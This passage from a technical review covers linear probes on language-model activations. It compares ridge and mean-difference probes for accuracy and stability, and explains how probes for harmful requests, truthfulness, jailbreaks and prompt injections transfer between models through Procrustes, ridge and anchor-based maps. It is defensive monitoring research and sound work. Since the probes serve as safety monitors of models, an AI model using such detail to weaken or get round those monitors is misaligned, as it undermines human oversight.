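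The learned direction has two parts: a signal part of length α along the teacher direction, and a noise part of length σ at right angles to it. In a large enough model, α and σ hardly vary from one training set to the next. Three equations determine them from δ, the penalty strength and how sharply the labels depend on the teacher direction. The cosine between the probe and the teacher is α / √(α² + σ²). As with the mean-difference probe, the stability, meaning the cosine between two probes trained on separate samples, is about the square of this:

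stability ≈ α² / (α² + σ²)

The probe's accuracy depends on α and σ only through their ratio. If the labels contain no randomness, the formula simplifies enough to calculate by hand:

| α / σ | Cosine with the teacher | Stability | Accuracy with noise-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 90% |

In this model, accuracy and stability rise together, so the same penalty strength maximises both. This is because all directions have equal variance, which makes Fisher's discriminant and the mean difference point the same way when there are unlimited prompts. The rules therefore differ only in how much noise they add.

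Real activations have much more variance in some directions than in others. Under the theory's assumptions, two mean-difference probes trained on separate samples of 100 prompts at width 4,096 would have a cosine of only about 0.015, even with noise-free labels, compared with the 0.974 measured on JBB-Behaviors. Gao and colleagues say they don't intend the model to describe activations realistically, but it does serve their purpose, which is to explain why the penalty affects both accuracy and stability.

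### Testing the theory on real activations

Gao and colleagues compared predicted with measured accuracy in 12 settings, which combined two models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), three datasets and two layers. Each setting had six training-set sizes. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the six sizes are in the same order by predicted and by measured accuracy, had a median of 0.86 and ranged from 0.60 to 1.00.

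These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each comes from only six sizes and the paper reports the penalty strength that gave the highest correlation for each setting.

The predictions also used measurements of the trained probes. The researchers trained a second classifier to stand in for the unknown teacher, measured how closely the probe's scores followed that classifier's scores, and put the resulting signal and noise levels into the accuracy formula. The test therefore supports the link between signal, noise and accuracy, but it doesn't test the three equations meant to predict signal and noise from n/p.

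### Accuracy on six models and six datasets

The benchmark in the same paper is more informative for choosing a rule. Gao and colleagues compared several probes on six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets. Three of the rules matter here:

- **Tuned ridge** tries 100 penalty strengths and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. If several tie, it keeps the strongest.
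- **Fixed ridge** uses a penalty strength of 1/n, which corresponds to the default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.
- **Mean difference** places the threshold halfway between the class averages.

For each rule they selected the layer with the highest validation accuracy and measured accuracy on separate test examples. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Dataset | Tuned ridge | Fixed ridge | Mean difference |
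|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (true or false statements about cities) | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| STSA (positive or negative film reviews) | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| Sarcasm (sarcastic or sincere headlines) | 92.6% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| CounterFact (true or false facts) | 84.3% | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| HateXplain (hateful or other posts) | 76.1% | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| Common (true or false common claims) | 73.4% | 67.1% | 69.9% |
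| Average | 86.6% | 83.6% | 82.7% |

Tuned ridge beat the mean difference by 3.96 percentage points on average. Most of this gain came from tuning the penalty rather than from logistic regression itself. Fixed ridge was less than one point better than the mean difference, and on Common it was worse in all six models. The choice of rule mattered least on Cities, where every probe was almost perfect.

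The advantage of tuned ridge over the mean difference was 7.15 points when averaged over all layers instead of measured at the best one. Choosing the layer carefully therefore closes part of the gap between the two methods.

These accuracies depend on the threshold as well as the direction. Ridge logistic regression fits its threshold to the training labels, but the midpoint between two averages can be a poor threshold if one class is more spread out than the other. Some of the 3.96 points may therefore come from a better threshold, and the gap in AUROC could be smaller.

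### Stability when a fifth of the data is missing

To measure stability, Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the training and validation examples, and computed the cosine between the resulting directions. They did this for every layer of three models on all six datasets. The median cosine, after averaging over layers, was 0.99 for the mean difference, 0.90 for tuned ridge and 0.81 for fixed ridge. Tuned ridge was more stable than fixed ridge in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

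All three numbers look higher than they would for probes trained on separate datasets, because any two runs share about 80% of their prompts and therefore most of the accidental differences between the classes. Even if the labels were random, two mean-difference probes trained this way would have a cosine of about 0.8. Correcting for this overlap lowers the 0.99 to roughly 0.95 for separate samples of the same size. That is close to the split-half cosines of 0.95 to 0.97 that Alpman and Altun measured for truthfulness and harmfulness. Logistic regression has no such simple correction, but 0.90 and 0.81 probably overstate its stability by more, since they are closer to what shared noise alone could produce.

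### Why the more accurate rule can be less stable

The theory has no trade-off between accuracy and stability, but on the benchmark, tuned ridge is more accurate and less stable than the mean difference. Unequal variances can explain this.

Suppose two directions have within-class variances of 1 and 0.01, and the classes don't truly differ in either. With 100 training prompts, the measured class averages will still typically differ by about 0.2 in the first direction and 0.02 in the second. The mean-difference probe uses these differences as its weights. Fisher's discriminant divides them by the variances, so its weights are about 0.2 and 2. The low-variance direction has the larger weight, even though it contains no information about the concept.

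The large weight in the second direction does little harm on new prompts from the same source, because activations vary so little in that direction that a weight of 2 adds no more noise to the score than a weight of 0.2 does in the first. But another sample of 100 prompts would produce a different weight of similar size, perhaps with the opposite sign, so the direction of w is unstable. The weight also becomes harmful on inputs that vary more in the second direction. If the standard deviation there rises from 0.1 to 1, the weight adds ten times as much noise.

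An earlier forum study, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, found this pattern on new datasets. Its author trained probes to tell true answers from false ones on Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 datasets and 400 questions per probe. Probes fitted with Fisher's discriminant did better than mean-difference probes on the dataset they were trained on, but worse on the others. The probe that generalised best used the mean difference. In the comments, someone who co-wrote one of the replicated papers reported the same result.

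Tuning the penalty doesn't remove the problem, because the validation prompts usually come from the same source as the training prompts. Tuning selects a weaker penalty whenever that improves accuracy on the validation prompts, which contain no inputs where the unstable weights would cause errors. On TruthfulQA, for example, moving from γ = 0.9 to the mean difference lowered the AUROC of Alpman and Altun's native probe by 0.06 but slightly raised that of the transferred probe.

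Stability alone, however, does not justify choosing the mean difference. A rule that returned the same arbitrary direction for every dataset would be stable but useless. In Gemma, a large part of the mean difference is irrelevant to the concept, so more prompts would only make the probe converge more reliably on a direction that detects the concept poorly.

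## How a probe is carried from one model to another

Most methods for transferring a probe assume a roughly linear correspondence between the two models' activations, which they estimate from the anchor texts.

### Why the correspondence might be linear

A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying its final activation by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that if two models of the same width give identical scores on every input, an invertible linear map converts one model's final activations into the other's.

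The main step of the proof fits on one line. Let g_A(x) and g_B(x) be the two final activations for an input x, and let U_A and U_B be the output matrices. Identical scores mean that U_A g_A(x) = U_B g_B(x). If the columns of U_A are linearly independent, different activations always give different scores, so we can solve for g_A:

g_A(x) = (U_AᵀU_A)⁻¹U_AᵀU_B g_B(x)

The matrix that multiplies g_B(x) is the same for every input. It is invertible if the columns of U_B are also independent and the activations span all d dimensions. If the models add a constant to each token's score, the activations can also differ by a constant offset. Lee and Kondor extend the result by showing that nearly identical scores imply a nearly linear relationship between the activations. This guarantee weakens if some changes in the activation barely affect the scores.

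Real transfer experiments are far from these conditions. Different models don't produce identical scores, and models from different families usually don't share a vocabulary. Researchers also tend to probe middle layers, and the layers after those are nonlinear, so two models could give identical outputs even if no linear map related their middle-layer activations. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may follow the rule only approximately, or follow a different rule.

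In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the middle layers of two models correspond linearly by joining the models. They ran GPT-2 small up to a middle layer, applied a linear map with an offset, and passed the result through the later layers of GPT-2 medium to get a prediction. The combined model had a next-token loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium (lower is better). The map therefore passed on nearly everything the smaller model could use. A pair of Pythia models did worse, with a combined loss of 3.99, compared with 3.60 and 3.14 for the two models separately.

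Those pairs came from the same families and shared training data. Across three families, Sadeghi and Becker found that linear maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in another model's activations on new neutral sentences, but only 13% to 47% on the texts used for their concepts. A single probe can still transfer well when the map predicts most of the activation poorly, because the map has to be accurate only along w.

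### The transfer rule

Call the source model A and the target model B, and suppose that h_A ≈ M h_B + b for every text. The matrix M has one row for each number in A's activation and one column for each number in B's. Substituting this into the source probe's score gives

w_A · h_A ≈ w_A · (M h_B + b) = (Mᵀw_A) · h_B + w_A · b

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The probe's direction in B is therefore Mᵀw_A, and its threshold is the old threshold minus w_A · b.

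For example, the probe for the four requests on graph paper has w_A = (3, −1) and a threshold of 6.5. Suppose the target has three numbers per activation, M has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), and b = (1, 2). Then Mᵀw_A is three times the first row minus the second, or (3, −1, 4). Since w_A · b is 1, the new threshold is 6.5 − 1 = 5.5.

If the target represents one harmful request as (2, 0, 1) and one harmless request as (−1, 1, 1), the new probe scores them 10 and 0. M and b turn these activations into (4, 1) and (1, 2), which the original probe scores 11 and 1. The original probe's scores are both higher by 1, so the two probes classify the requests identically.

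M maps the target to the source, and it is easy to reverse the two by mistake. Suppose instead that the target has the same two numbers as the source, but the second is ten times larger. The harmful requests are then at (4, 10) and (5, 30), and the harmless ones at (1, 20) and (2, 40). The correct direction, (3, −0.1), gives the original scores of 11, 12, 1 and 2. Applying the source-to-target map to w_A gives (3, −10), which scores the harmful requests −88 and −285 and the harmless ones −197 and −394. The AUROC falls from 1 to 3/4.

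Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect of this mistake on real models. In the four transfers into Gemma, the forward rule gave retention between −10% and 17%, while the correct rule gave 86% to 91%. The forward rule is correct for steering, where a researcher adds a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

Chen and colleagues had already used an equivalent method, mapping the activations of Pythia-160m into the space of the smaller Pythia-70m and applying a probe trained there. The probe's accuracy, averaged over eight classification datasets, was about the same as that of a probe trained on the larger model. They fitted maps in both directions at once, with a penalty that pushed each map toward the inverse of the other.

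### Ridge regression

The most direct way to estimate M is to predict each of the source's numbers from all of the target's numbers. For two models of width 4,096, M has about 16.8 million entries. A few hundred or even a few thousand anchor texts leave many matrices that fit perfectly, which is the same problem that labelled prompts cause for w. Ridge regression therefore adds a penalty on large entries and minimizes

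Σ ‖h_A − M h_B − b‖² + α‖M‖²

where the sum runs over the anchor texts and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. After subtracting each model's average anchor activation, the solution is

M = C_AB(C_BB + αI)⁻¹

Here C_AB is the sum of h_A h_Bᵀ over the anchors, and C_BB is the sum of h_B h_Bᵀ over the same anchors. C_AB measures how the two models' activations vary together.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their 12,800 anchor texts were 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half, and they chose α on another 3,200 texts. The 81% to 91% retention mentioned earlier for truthfulness and sentiment comes from these maps and covers all six ordered pairs of models. Retention was 89% to 96% for a third concept, whether the model could answer a trivia question correctly in any of six attempts.

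These results are consistent, but the six pairs are not independent, since each model appears in four of them. The researchers also used the target's labels to choose how much to shrink the covariance. That probably made little difference, because the best setting was similar in all three models.

### The Procrustes map

A Procrustes map is more restricted. It can rotate or reflect the activation space but can't stretch it, so it preserves lengths and angles. If the models' widths differ, or there are fewer anchors than dimensions, it preserves them only for the directions it keeps and discards the rest.

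The calculation starts from the matrix C = Σ h_B h_Aᵀ, again with the average anchor activations subtracted. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as C = P S Qᵀ. The columns of Q are directions in the source, the columns of P are their partners in the target, and the diagonal matrix S records how strongly each pair varies together. The Procrustes map replaces every nonzero entry of S with 1:

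R = P Qᵀ

R then maps each source direction to its partner without changing its length. Mapping back from the target to the source uses Rᵀ, so the transfer rule gives w_B = R w_A. The forward and backward rules agree here, so either can be used.

We can check this on the earlier example, where the second model stores the same two numbers in the opposite order. If we use the four requests as anchors, without their labels, C has the rows (−1, 5) and (10, −1). Setting its singular values to 1 gives a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two coordinates. It turns (3, −1) into (−1, 3), the direction that restored the original scores.

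Alpman and Altun used this map in the experiments described earlier, with 600 anchor texts. Over all 30 pairs of models, mean-difference probes had a typical AUROC of 0.88 across four tasks, with about 94% retention. On the 18 pairs that included Llama or OLMo, which they added later, retention ranged from 87% on TruthfulQA to 99% on hh-rlhf.

A probe can also be carried through two maps in sequence, from one model to a second and then to a third, with different anchors for each step. In tests, the median chain kept at least 96% of the performance of direct transfer on every task, but the worst kept only 47%. An organisation that upgrades its model repeatedly should therefore map each probe directly from the original model if it can still run that model.

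The two studies disagree somewhat about which map is better. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the Procrustes map was about as good as ridge regression in 10 of 12 cases. It was clearly worse for sentiment probes transferred into Gemma, where retention was 57% and 76% with Procrustes and 86% and 91% with ridge regression. Alpman and Altun found an average AUROC of 0.88 for Procrustes and 0.85 for ridge regression, even though ridge regression predicted the anchor activations more closely. One difference is that Sadeghi and Becker used the covariance-adjusted probes that detect best in the target model, while Alpman and Altun used mean-difference probes for this comparison. Sadeghi and Becker also had about 21 times as many anchors, although the next section shows that more anchors alone did not reverse the ranking.

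### Which layers to pair

Each of these maps connects one layer of the source to one layer of the target. Researchers usually match layers by relative depth. Alpman and Altun's setting of 60% depth pairs the 19th of 32 layers in Llama with the 29th of 48 in Gemma. Chen and colleagues instead searched for the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated most strongly with those of the chosen layer in the smaller one.

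Layer depth can greatly affect how well a probe transfers. When Alpman and Altun moved from 60% to 50% depth in both models, the typical AUROC of transferred TruthfulQA probes fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in their first 12 model pairs. The native probes fell only from 0.87 to 0.81, so most of the loss came from the transfer. On hh-rlhf, the AUROC hardly changed.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network to predict every layer of one model from a weighted mixture of all the layers of another, instead of assuming that each layer has a single counterpart. The weights depend on the prompt. Across 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method predicted activations more accurately than pairing layers by relative depth. The learned weights mostly followed depth, but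 each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers.

Their method also transferred a probe for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) better than the fixed pairings did. But its weights change with every prompt, so the map has to run alongside the probe, which they report takes only about 0.06 milliseconds per transfer. Ridge and Procrustes maps avoid this step because they can be combined with the probe into a single direction in the target model.

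### Angles to shared texts

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. They describe each prompt by how similar its activation is to the activations of the anchor texts, and they train the probe on those similarities. Bakker and Louizos built them as follows:

1. Join the activations from all layers into one long vector for each anchor. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, this vector has 131,072 entries.
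2. Build the same kind of vector for the prompt.
3. Compute the angle between the prompt's vector and each anchor's vector. With 300 anchors, this gives 300 angles, whatever the model's width or number of layers.
4. Train a linear probe on the source model's angles, then apply it unchanged to the target's.

Using all the layers removes the need to pair them, but monitoring then requires reading every layer and comparing each prompt with every anchor. Alpman and Altun measured 148 megabytes of stored anchor activations for this method, compared with 7 kilobytes for a probe transferred by a Procrustes map.

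The method works if the angles between requests are the same in both models, as they are when one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's. For example, requests at (4, 1) and (1, 2) are 49 degrees apart as seen from the origin. Swapping the coordinates leaves that angle unchanged, but making the second coordinate ten times larger reduces it to 19 degrees. A few directions with very large activations can therefore dominate the angles in one model but not in another.

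Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep at least 85% of the same-model probe's advantage over guessing. This is the lowest of four averages:

- 99% for predicting which answer option the model will choose
- 91% for predicting which option is correct
- 88% for predicting whether a maths solution will turn out to be correct
- 85% for detecting unsafe responses

For each target model, they used the source probe that had transferred best to the other labelled models, so they needed no labels for the target. Averaging over all source probes instead lowers retention to about 89% for correct options and 79% for maths.

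The averages also conceal large differences between datasets. On two-option TruthfulQA questions, transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.891 for same-model probes. Choosing the source probe raised the average for transferred probes only to 0.731. Most of the loss occurred when probes were transferred to Llama-3.2-3B, the model that answered these questions least accurately. Probes from every other model performed close to chance on it, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well.

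Probes transferred to GPT-OSS-20B had a similar problem with maths. Their AUROC was 0.52, compared with about 0.79 for probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself. In both cases the target's activations contained the information, but the source's boundary did not separate the classes.

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) uses a simpler version with one layer per model. Kim and Han subtracted the average anchor activation and used cosines instead of angles. Their 300 anchors came from 15 general language benchmarks. They trained logistic regression probes for ten properties on four models and tested them on a fifth, taking each model in turn as the target. The average AUROC was 0.95 when the target was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi. The probes did much worse on Gemma for several properties. For scientific reasoning, for example, the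 AUROC was 0.56 on Gemma and 0.93 to 0.96 on the other models.

The 0.95 probably overstates the probes' performance, because the positive and negative examples for some properties came from different datasets. The toxicity probe distinguished toxic comments from news articles, which it could do by genre alone, and it scored 1.00. For anger and joy, whose positive and negative examples came from one dataset, the average was 0.77. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer by how well the directions for these properties agreed across models, which seems to require labelled prompts from the target.

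### A disagreement about relative representations

Alpman and Altun reimplemented Bakker and Louizos's all-layer method with logistic regression and measured only about 52% retention. Its typical AUROC across four tasks was 0.71, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression probes transferred by a Procrustes map and 0.88 for mean-difference probes. Probes trained and tested on the angles within the same model reached 0.75 to 0.98, so the reimplementation could detect the concepts but lost accuracy in the transfer.

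The two tests differ in many ways:

| | Bakker and Louizos | Alpman and Altun |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor texts | 300 or 600 examples from the task's own training set | 600 neutral sentences from SQuAD |
| What the probes detect | Correct trivia answers, unsafe responses, correct maths solutions | Harmful requests, true answers, hard maths problems |
| Labelled prompts (n) | About 470 to 2,000 | 108 to 300 |
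| Model families | Mainly Llama, Mistral and Qwen | Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo |
| Source probe | The one that transfers best to other labelled models | Every source model, reported as a median over pairs |

The choice of source probe can explain only a small part of the gap, since it changed Bakker and Louizos's averages by about 2 to 9 percentage points. Differences in activation size between layers also seem to matter only a little. When Alpman and Altun scaled every layer's activations to the same length before joining them, retention rose to 57%.

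The anchors are an obvious possible cause. If every prompt in a task is about equally far from a set of Wikipedia questions and passages, the angles may not capture much of how the prompts differ from each other. Anchors taken from the same task give more varied angles. But Kim and Han also used general texts as anchors, and their probes transferred well between four model families.

Another possible explanation is that some probes transfer poorly to Gemma models. Two of Alpman and Altun's six models are Gemma models, so 18 of their 30 pairs involve at least one. Bakker and Louizos had no Gemma model in their main tests of trivia and safety. When they later applied their probes to Gemma-3-12B, trivia transfer remained strong, but the AUROC for unsafe responses was only 0.63 on one dataset and 0.73 on the other.

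The cause isn't settled, because the published comparisons change the anchors, tasks and models together. Running both sets of anchors on the same tasks and models would show how much the anchors matter. For now, the 85% figure applies to anchors from the task itself, and neutral text may not give the same retention.

### Aligning only what the probes can see

The scores of k linear probes on the source model depend only on a subspace of at most k dimensions, out of the several thousand in the activation space. If the rows of a matrix W are the probes' directions, moving an activation along any direction v with Wv = 0 changes none of the scores.

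Lee and Kondor proved that two models need to share only this visible part. If probes on one model can produce the same set of scores on every input as probes on the other, an invertible linear map connects the two visible parts. The models can have different widths, and the rest of their activation spaces need not correspond. Matching the set of probe scores is much easier than matching outputs exactly, though real probes do so only approximately.

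The method computes a singular value decomposition of W and keeps the directions with non-negligible singular values. Projecting a source activation onto these directions leaves at most k numbers. Ridge regression on unlabelled texts then relates those numbers to the target model's activations. Adding near-duplicate probes helps little, because they make the calculation less stable and cover little more of the activation space.

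Lee and Kondor transferred 11 probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B in this way and reported results for five of them. On Mistral, the AUROC was 0.97 for sentiment and 0.93 for toxicity, close to the 0.98 that both probes scored on Qwen. For jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training), the AUROC fell from 0.97 on Qwen to 0.67 on Mistral. Transfer to a randomly initialised model gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63, so most of the successful transfers depended on what Mistral had learned.

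For a probe that is already in the set, this method has no accuracy advantage over an ordinary ridge map with the same penalty. Combining the transfer rule with the ridge formula gives

Mᵀw_A = (C_BB + αI)⁻¹C_BA w_A

where C_BA is the transpose of C_AB. This is exactly the solution for predicting the source probe's score directly from the target's activations. The other dimensions of the source never enter the calculation, so removing them first changes nothing. Lee and Kondor's measurements agree: for toxicity and sentiment, alignment of the full space and of the visible part gave the same AUROCs to three decimal places.

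The methods give different results for concepts outside the set. Lee and Kondor left out a probe for privacy violations, only 1.4% of which lay in the part of the space covered by the other probes. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.93 with the full map and 0.68 with the restricted one. They consider the lower score an advantage because it shows that the set doesn't cover the concept, and they call successful transfers of uncovered concepts silent failures.

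That description seems too harsh, since a transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.93 works. The difficulty is that measuring this AUROC requires target labels. The share of a probe that lies in the visible part is more useful here, because a researcher can compute it from the source alone. It is still a cautious test, since with the full set of 11 probes, a cut-off of 5% would have rejected 5 of 21 concepts whose probes had AUROCs of at least 0.75 on all three target models.

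### Averaging probes from several models

A researcher who has trained probes on several models with the same labelled prompts can transfer them all to the target model and average them. Alpman and Altun transfer each mean-difference probe with its own Procrustes map, scale it to length 1, and take the mean, which is still a single direction.

They tested this on all six models, using only sources from other families. On the three tasks where single-source probes performed noticeably worse than the native probe, averaging closed 38% to 46% of the gap. For TruthfulQA on Gemma-4-12B, for example, the AUROC was 0.841 for the typical single-source probe, 0.871 for the averaged probe and 0.907 for the native probe, so averaging closed 45% of the gap.

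The absolute gains were modest because the gaps were already small, with median improvements of 0.018 on TruthfulQA, 0.012 on MATH-500 and 0.006 on XSTest. The percentages also exclude targets where the single-source probe already matched or beat the native one, a rule the researchers adopted after seeing the results. Still, averaging came within about 0.01 of the best single source on every task, and identifying that source would have required labels from the target. Most of the benefit came from adding a second source family, and a third raised the AUROC by less than 0.004.

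Kim and Han average directions before mapping them to the target. They describe each source direction by its cosines with the 300 anchors, average these cosines across models, and multiply the result by the target's matrix of scaled anchor activations. For a single source, this amounts to multiplying w by a matrix much like C in the Procrustes calculation, but with its singular values unchanged. Unlike a Procrustes map, the method therefore gives extra weight to directions along which the anchors vary strongly. Kim and Han used the resulting directions mainly for steering, so their AUROC of 0.95 doesn't measure how well this kind of averaging works for detection.

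Averaging can cancel only errors that differ between sources, such as inaccuracies in each map and peculiarities of each model. An irrelevant feature that the harmful prompts share affects every source probe, so it remains in the average. Alpman and Altun's measurements fit this. After they corrected for sampling noise, averaging raised the cosine between the transferred and native directions by 0.07 to 0.13, while the split-half cosine of the probes hardly changed. Adding source models improves the transfer, but it is a poor substitute for adding labelled prompts.

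## How the unlabelled anchor texts limit transfer

The shortage of samples that leaves a probe's direction undetermined also limits the map between the models. Once the average activation is subtracted, the activations of N anchor texts span at most N − 1 dimensions, so 600 texts give a map of rank at most 599, even if both models have a width of 4,096. The map discards any part of the probe outside that span.

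The Procrustes map starts from the matrix C = Σ h_B h_Aᵀ, summed over the anchor texts. Multiplying C by a source direction v gives the sum of the target activations h_B, each weighted by the dot product of v and the centred source activation h_A. If v is at right angles to every h_A, these dot products are all zero, so Cv is zero. Ridge regression also uses C, so both methods lose the part of the probe that is at right angles to the source model's anchor activations.

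Suppose a source model has three numbers per activation, and the activations for the three anchor texts are (1, 0, 2), (−1, 1, 2) and (0, −1, 2). Their average is (0, 0, 2), so subtracting it makes the third number zero for every anchor. The anchors therefore don't determine which target direction corresponds to the third number. A probe with direction (3, −1, 2) transfers as if its direction were (3, −1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the original.

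### How much of the probe lies outside the span

Alpman and Altun estimated how far this limit lowers the highest cosine that a transferred mean-difference probe could have with the native one. They used 600 anchors and the first 12 model pairs, and corrected for sampling noise in the probes:

| Task | Loss at 60% depth | Loss at 50% depth |
|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| XSTest | 15.9% | 11.3% |
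| TruthfulQA | 18.3% | 23.5% |
| MATH-500 | 30.4% | 23.8% |

With a loss of 30.4%, the cosine could not exceed about 0.70 even if the map were otherwise perfect. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only 0.38 with its own projection onto 599 of them, a loss of 62%. Much of what separates harmful from harmless requests therefore lies along directions in which sentences about Wikipedia topics also vary.

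The loss of direction poorly predicts the loss of accuracy. MATH-500 has the largest span loss at 60% depth, but its retention is about 95%. The share of a probe's weight inside the leading anchor directions also had almost no correlation with retention (0.01 across the four tasks), although Alpman and Altun had expected logistic regression probes to transfer badly because they put weight outside those directions. Projecting the probes onto the anchor subspace before transfer raised AUROC by 0.066 on TruthfulQA and lowered it by 0.091 on XSTest and 0.121 on MATH-500.

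The missing directions may matter very little when the anchors resemble the test texts. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a Procrustes map to rotate activations for claims in other languages towards those for English claims. The anchors leave the rotation undetermined in some directions, but these directions account for at most 1.7% of a new activation. Choosing a different rotation in those directions changes the AUROC by less than 0.001.

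A map can still have too few dimensions. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a small solo project posted on a forum, deliberately restricted the map's rank. A topic probe transferred from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B was at chance with rank 4 but reached 97% accuracy with rank 128, compared with 98.6% for the native probe. Sentiment needed more dimensions and reached only about 75% at rank 256, compared with 86% natively. From Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, sentiment and toxicity probes transferred poorly at every rank, so something other than rank limited them.

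### From 600 to 20,000 anchors

Because anchors need no labels, the obvious remedy is to use more of them. Alpman and Altun increased the number of SQuAD sentences in steps, keeping the earlier sentences each time, and repeated the transfer for all 30 model pairs. These are the AUROCs of mean-difference probes under the Procrustes map, averaged over the four tasks:

| Anchor texts (N) | AUROC |
|---|---|
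| 600 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.888 |
| 5,000 | 0.890 |
| 20,000 | 0.891 |

With 5,000 anchors, N − 1 exceeds the width of every model tested, so the number of texts no longer restricts the rank. Removing that restriction raised AUROC by less than 0.01. Most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, which rose from 0.806 to 0.828 in a related run with 5,000 anchors, while hh-rlhf stayed at about 0.98.

Adding anchors improved the transferred probes' direction much more than their AUROC. Between 600 and 20,000 anchors, the average cosine between the transferred and native probes rose from 0.284 to 0.434, reducing the angle from about 74 to 64 degrees. The remaining angle comes from sampling noise in the probes and real differences between the models. The next section separates these two effects.

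The separation between the classes' scores relative to their spread rose only from 2.05 to 2.17, and the AUROC depends on this ratio. This is probably because the cosine weights every direction equally, while directions in which activations hardly vary have little effect on scores. More anchors can restore such directions and improve the cosine without changing how the probe ranks most prompts.

Logistic regression probes, which give low-variance directions more weight, gained more, improving from 0.820 to 0.863 on the same four tasks. The number of anchors also mattered more when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. Alpman and Altun trained a probe for prompt injections (attempts to override a model's instructions) on 392 prompts from the xTRam1 dataset and tested it on 116 prompts from another dataset, deepset. The AUROC of the transferred mean-difference probe rose from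 0.778 with 600 anchors to 0.870 with 20,000.

### Maps that fit the anchors better but transfer worse

The Procrustes map can only rotate, so a more flexible map might make better use of 20,000 texts. Alpman and Altun compared it with ridge regression and three nonlinear maps. One of these, kernel ridge regression, predicts activations from similarities between texts, so it can fit curved relationships. The other two are neural networks, one that learns the map from scratch and one that learns a correction to the Procrustes map.

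They measured fit by R², the share of the variance in the source model's activations that a map predicts on 1,000 new SQuAD sentences:

| Map | R² at N = 20,000 | AUROC at N = 600 | AUROC at N = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes, scaled | 0.41 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Procrustes with a neural correction | 0.58 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Neural network from scratch | 0.64 | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| Ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
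| Kernel ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.856 | 0.875 |

The scaled version multiplies every prediction of the Procrustes map by the same number, about 0.66. This raises R² from 0.23 to 0.41 because predictions that are only partly right have smaller squared errors when they are shorter. Multiplying every score by a positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. Part of the Procrustes map's poor fit is therefore irrelevant to probes. Even after scaling, though, the map fits much worse than the alternatives but transfers probes better.

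The margins are modest, about 0.02 between Procrustes and ridge regression with 20,000 anchors. They are also consistent, since Procrustes had the highest AUROC on all four tasks with 600 anchors. The 30 pairs share six models, so they are not 30 independent tests. These models have 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in small models, each trained on a single language. They fitted maps on about 4,000 translated sentence pairs per language pair and tested whether a mapped sentence landed closest to its own translation. An unrestricted linear map had a lower squared error than Procrustes (0.44 against 0.69) but found the right translation less often (81% against 89%). They suggest that the linear map reduces its error by stretching some directions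 more than others, which distorts the angles used to find the nearest sentence.

Rotations were not better for the sentiment probes that Sadeghi and Becker transferred into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker used more anchors, but this doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because Alpman and Altun's ridge maps did worse than Procrustes rotations with both 5,000 and 20,000 anchors. The probes and models also differed, and nobody has yet varied these separately.

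Two other studies also found that more flexible maps work better for some purposes. In one setting in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), steering directions transferred with a rotation had only 85% of the effect of those transferred with ridge regression. In *Multi-Way Representation Alignment*, Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues aligned three or more models at once and found that maps that strictly preserve distances were suboptimal.

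### Why a closer fit can distort the probe

Ridge regression minimizes the squared error on the anchor texts. It can shrink a direction along which those texts hardly vary, because doing so adds little to the error. If the concept depends on that direction, the probe loses part of its signal.

Suppose the directions of two models match one to one, and each pair has the same variance e in neutral text and is perfectly correlated. Ridge regression then multiplies the probe's component along each direction by

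e / (e + α)

where α is the penalty, expressed here in the same units as the variance. The Procrustes map multiplies every component by 1.

If two directions have variances of 9 and 1 and the penalty is 3, ridge regression multiplies the components along them by 0.75 and 0.25. When the class averages differ by 3 in each direction, the mean-difference probe in the source model is (3, 3). Procrustes leaves it at (3, 3), but ridge regression changes it to (2.25, 0.75).

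If activations within each class are Gaussian with the same variances of 9 and 1, the classes are one standard deviation apart in the first direction and three in the second. Ridge regression has therefore reduced the weight on the more informative direction. The AUROC is 0.91 with the Procrustes probe and 0.83 with the ridge probe.

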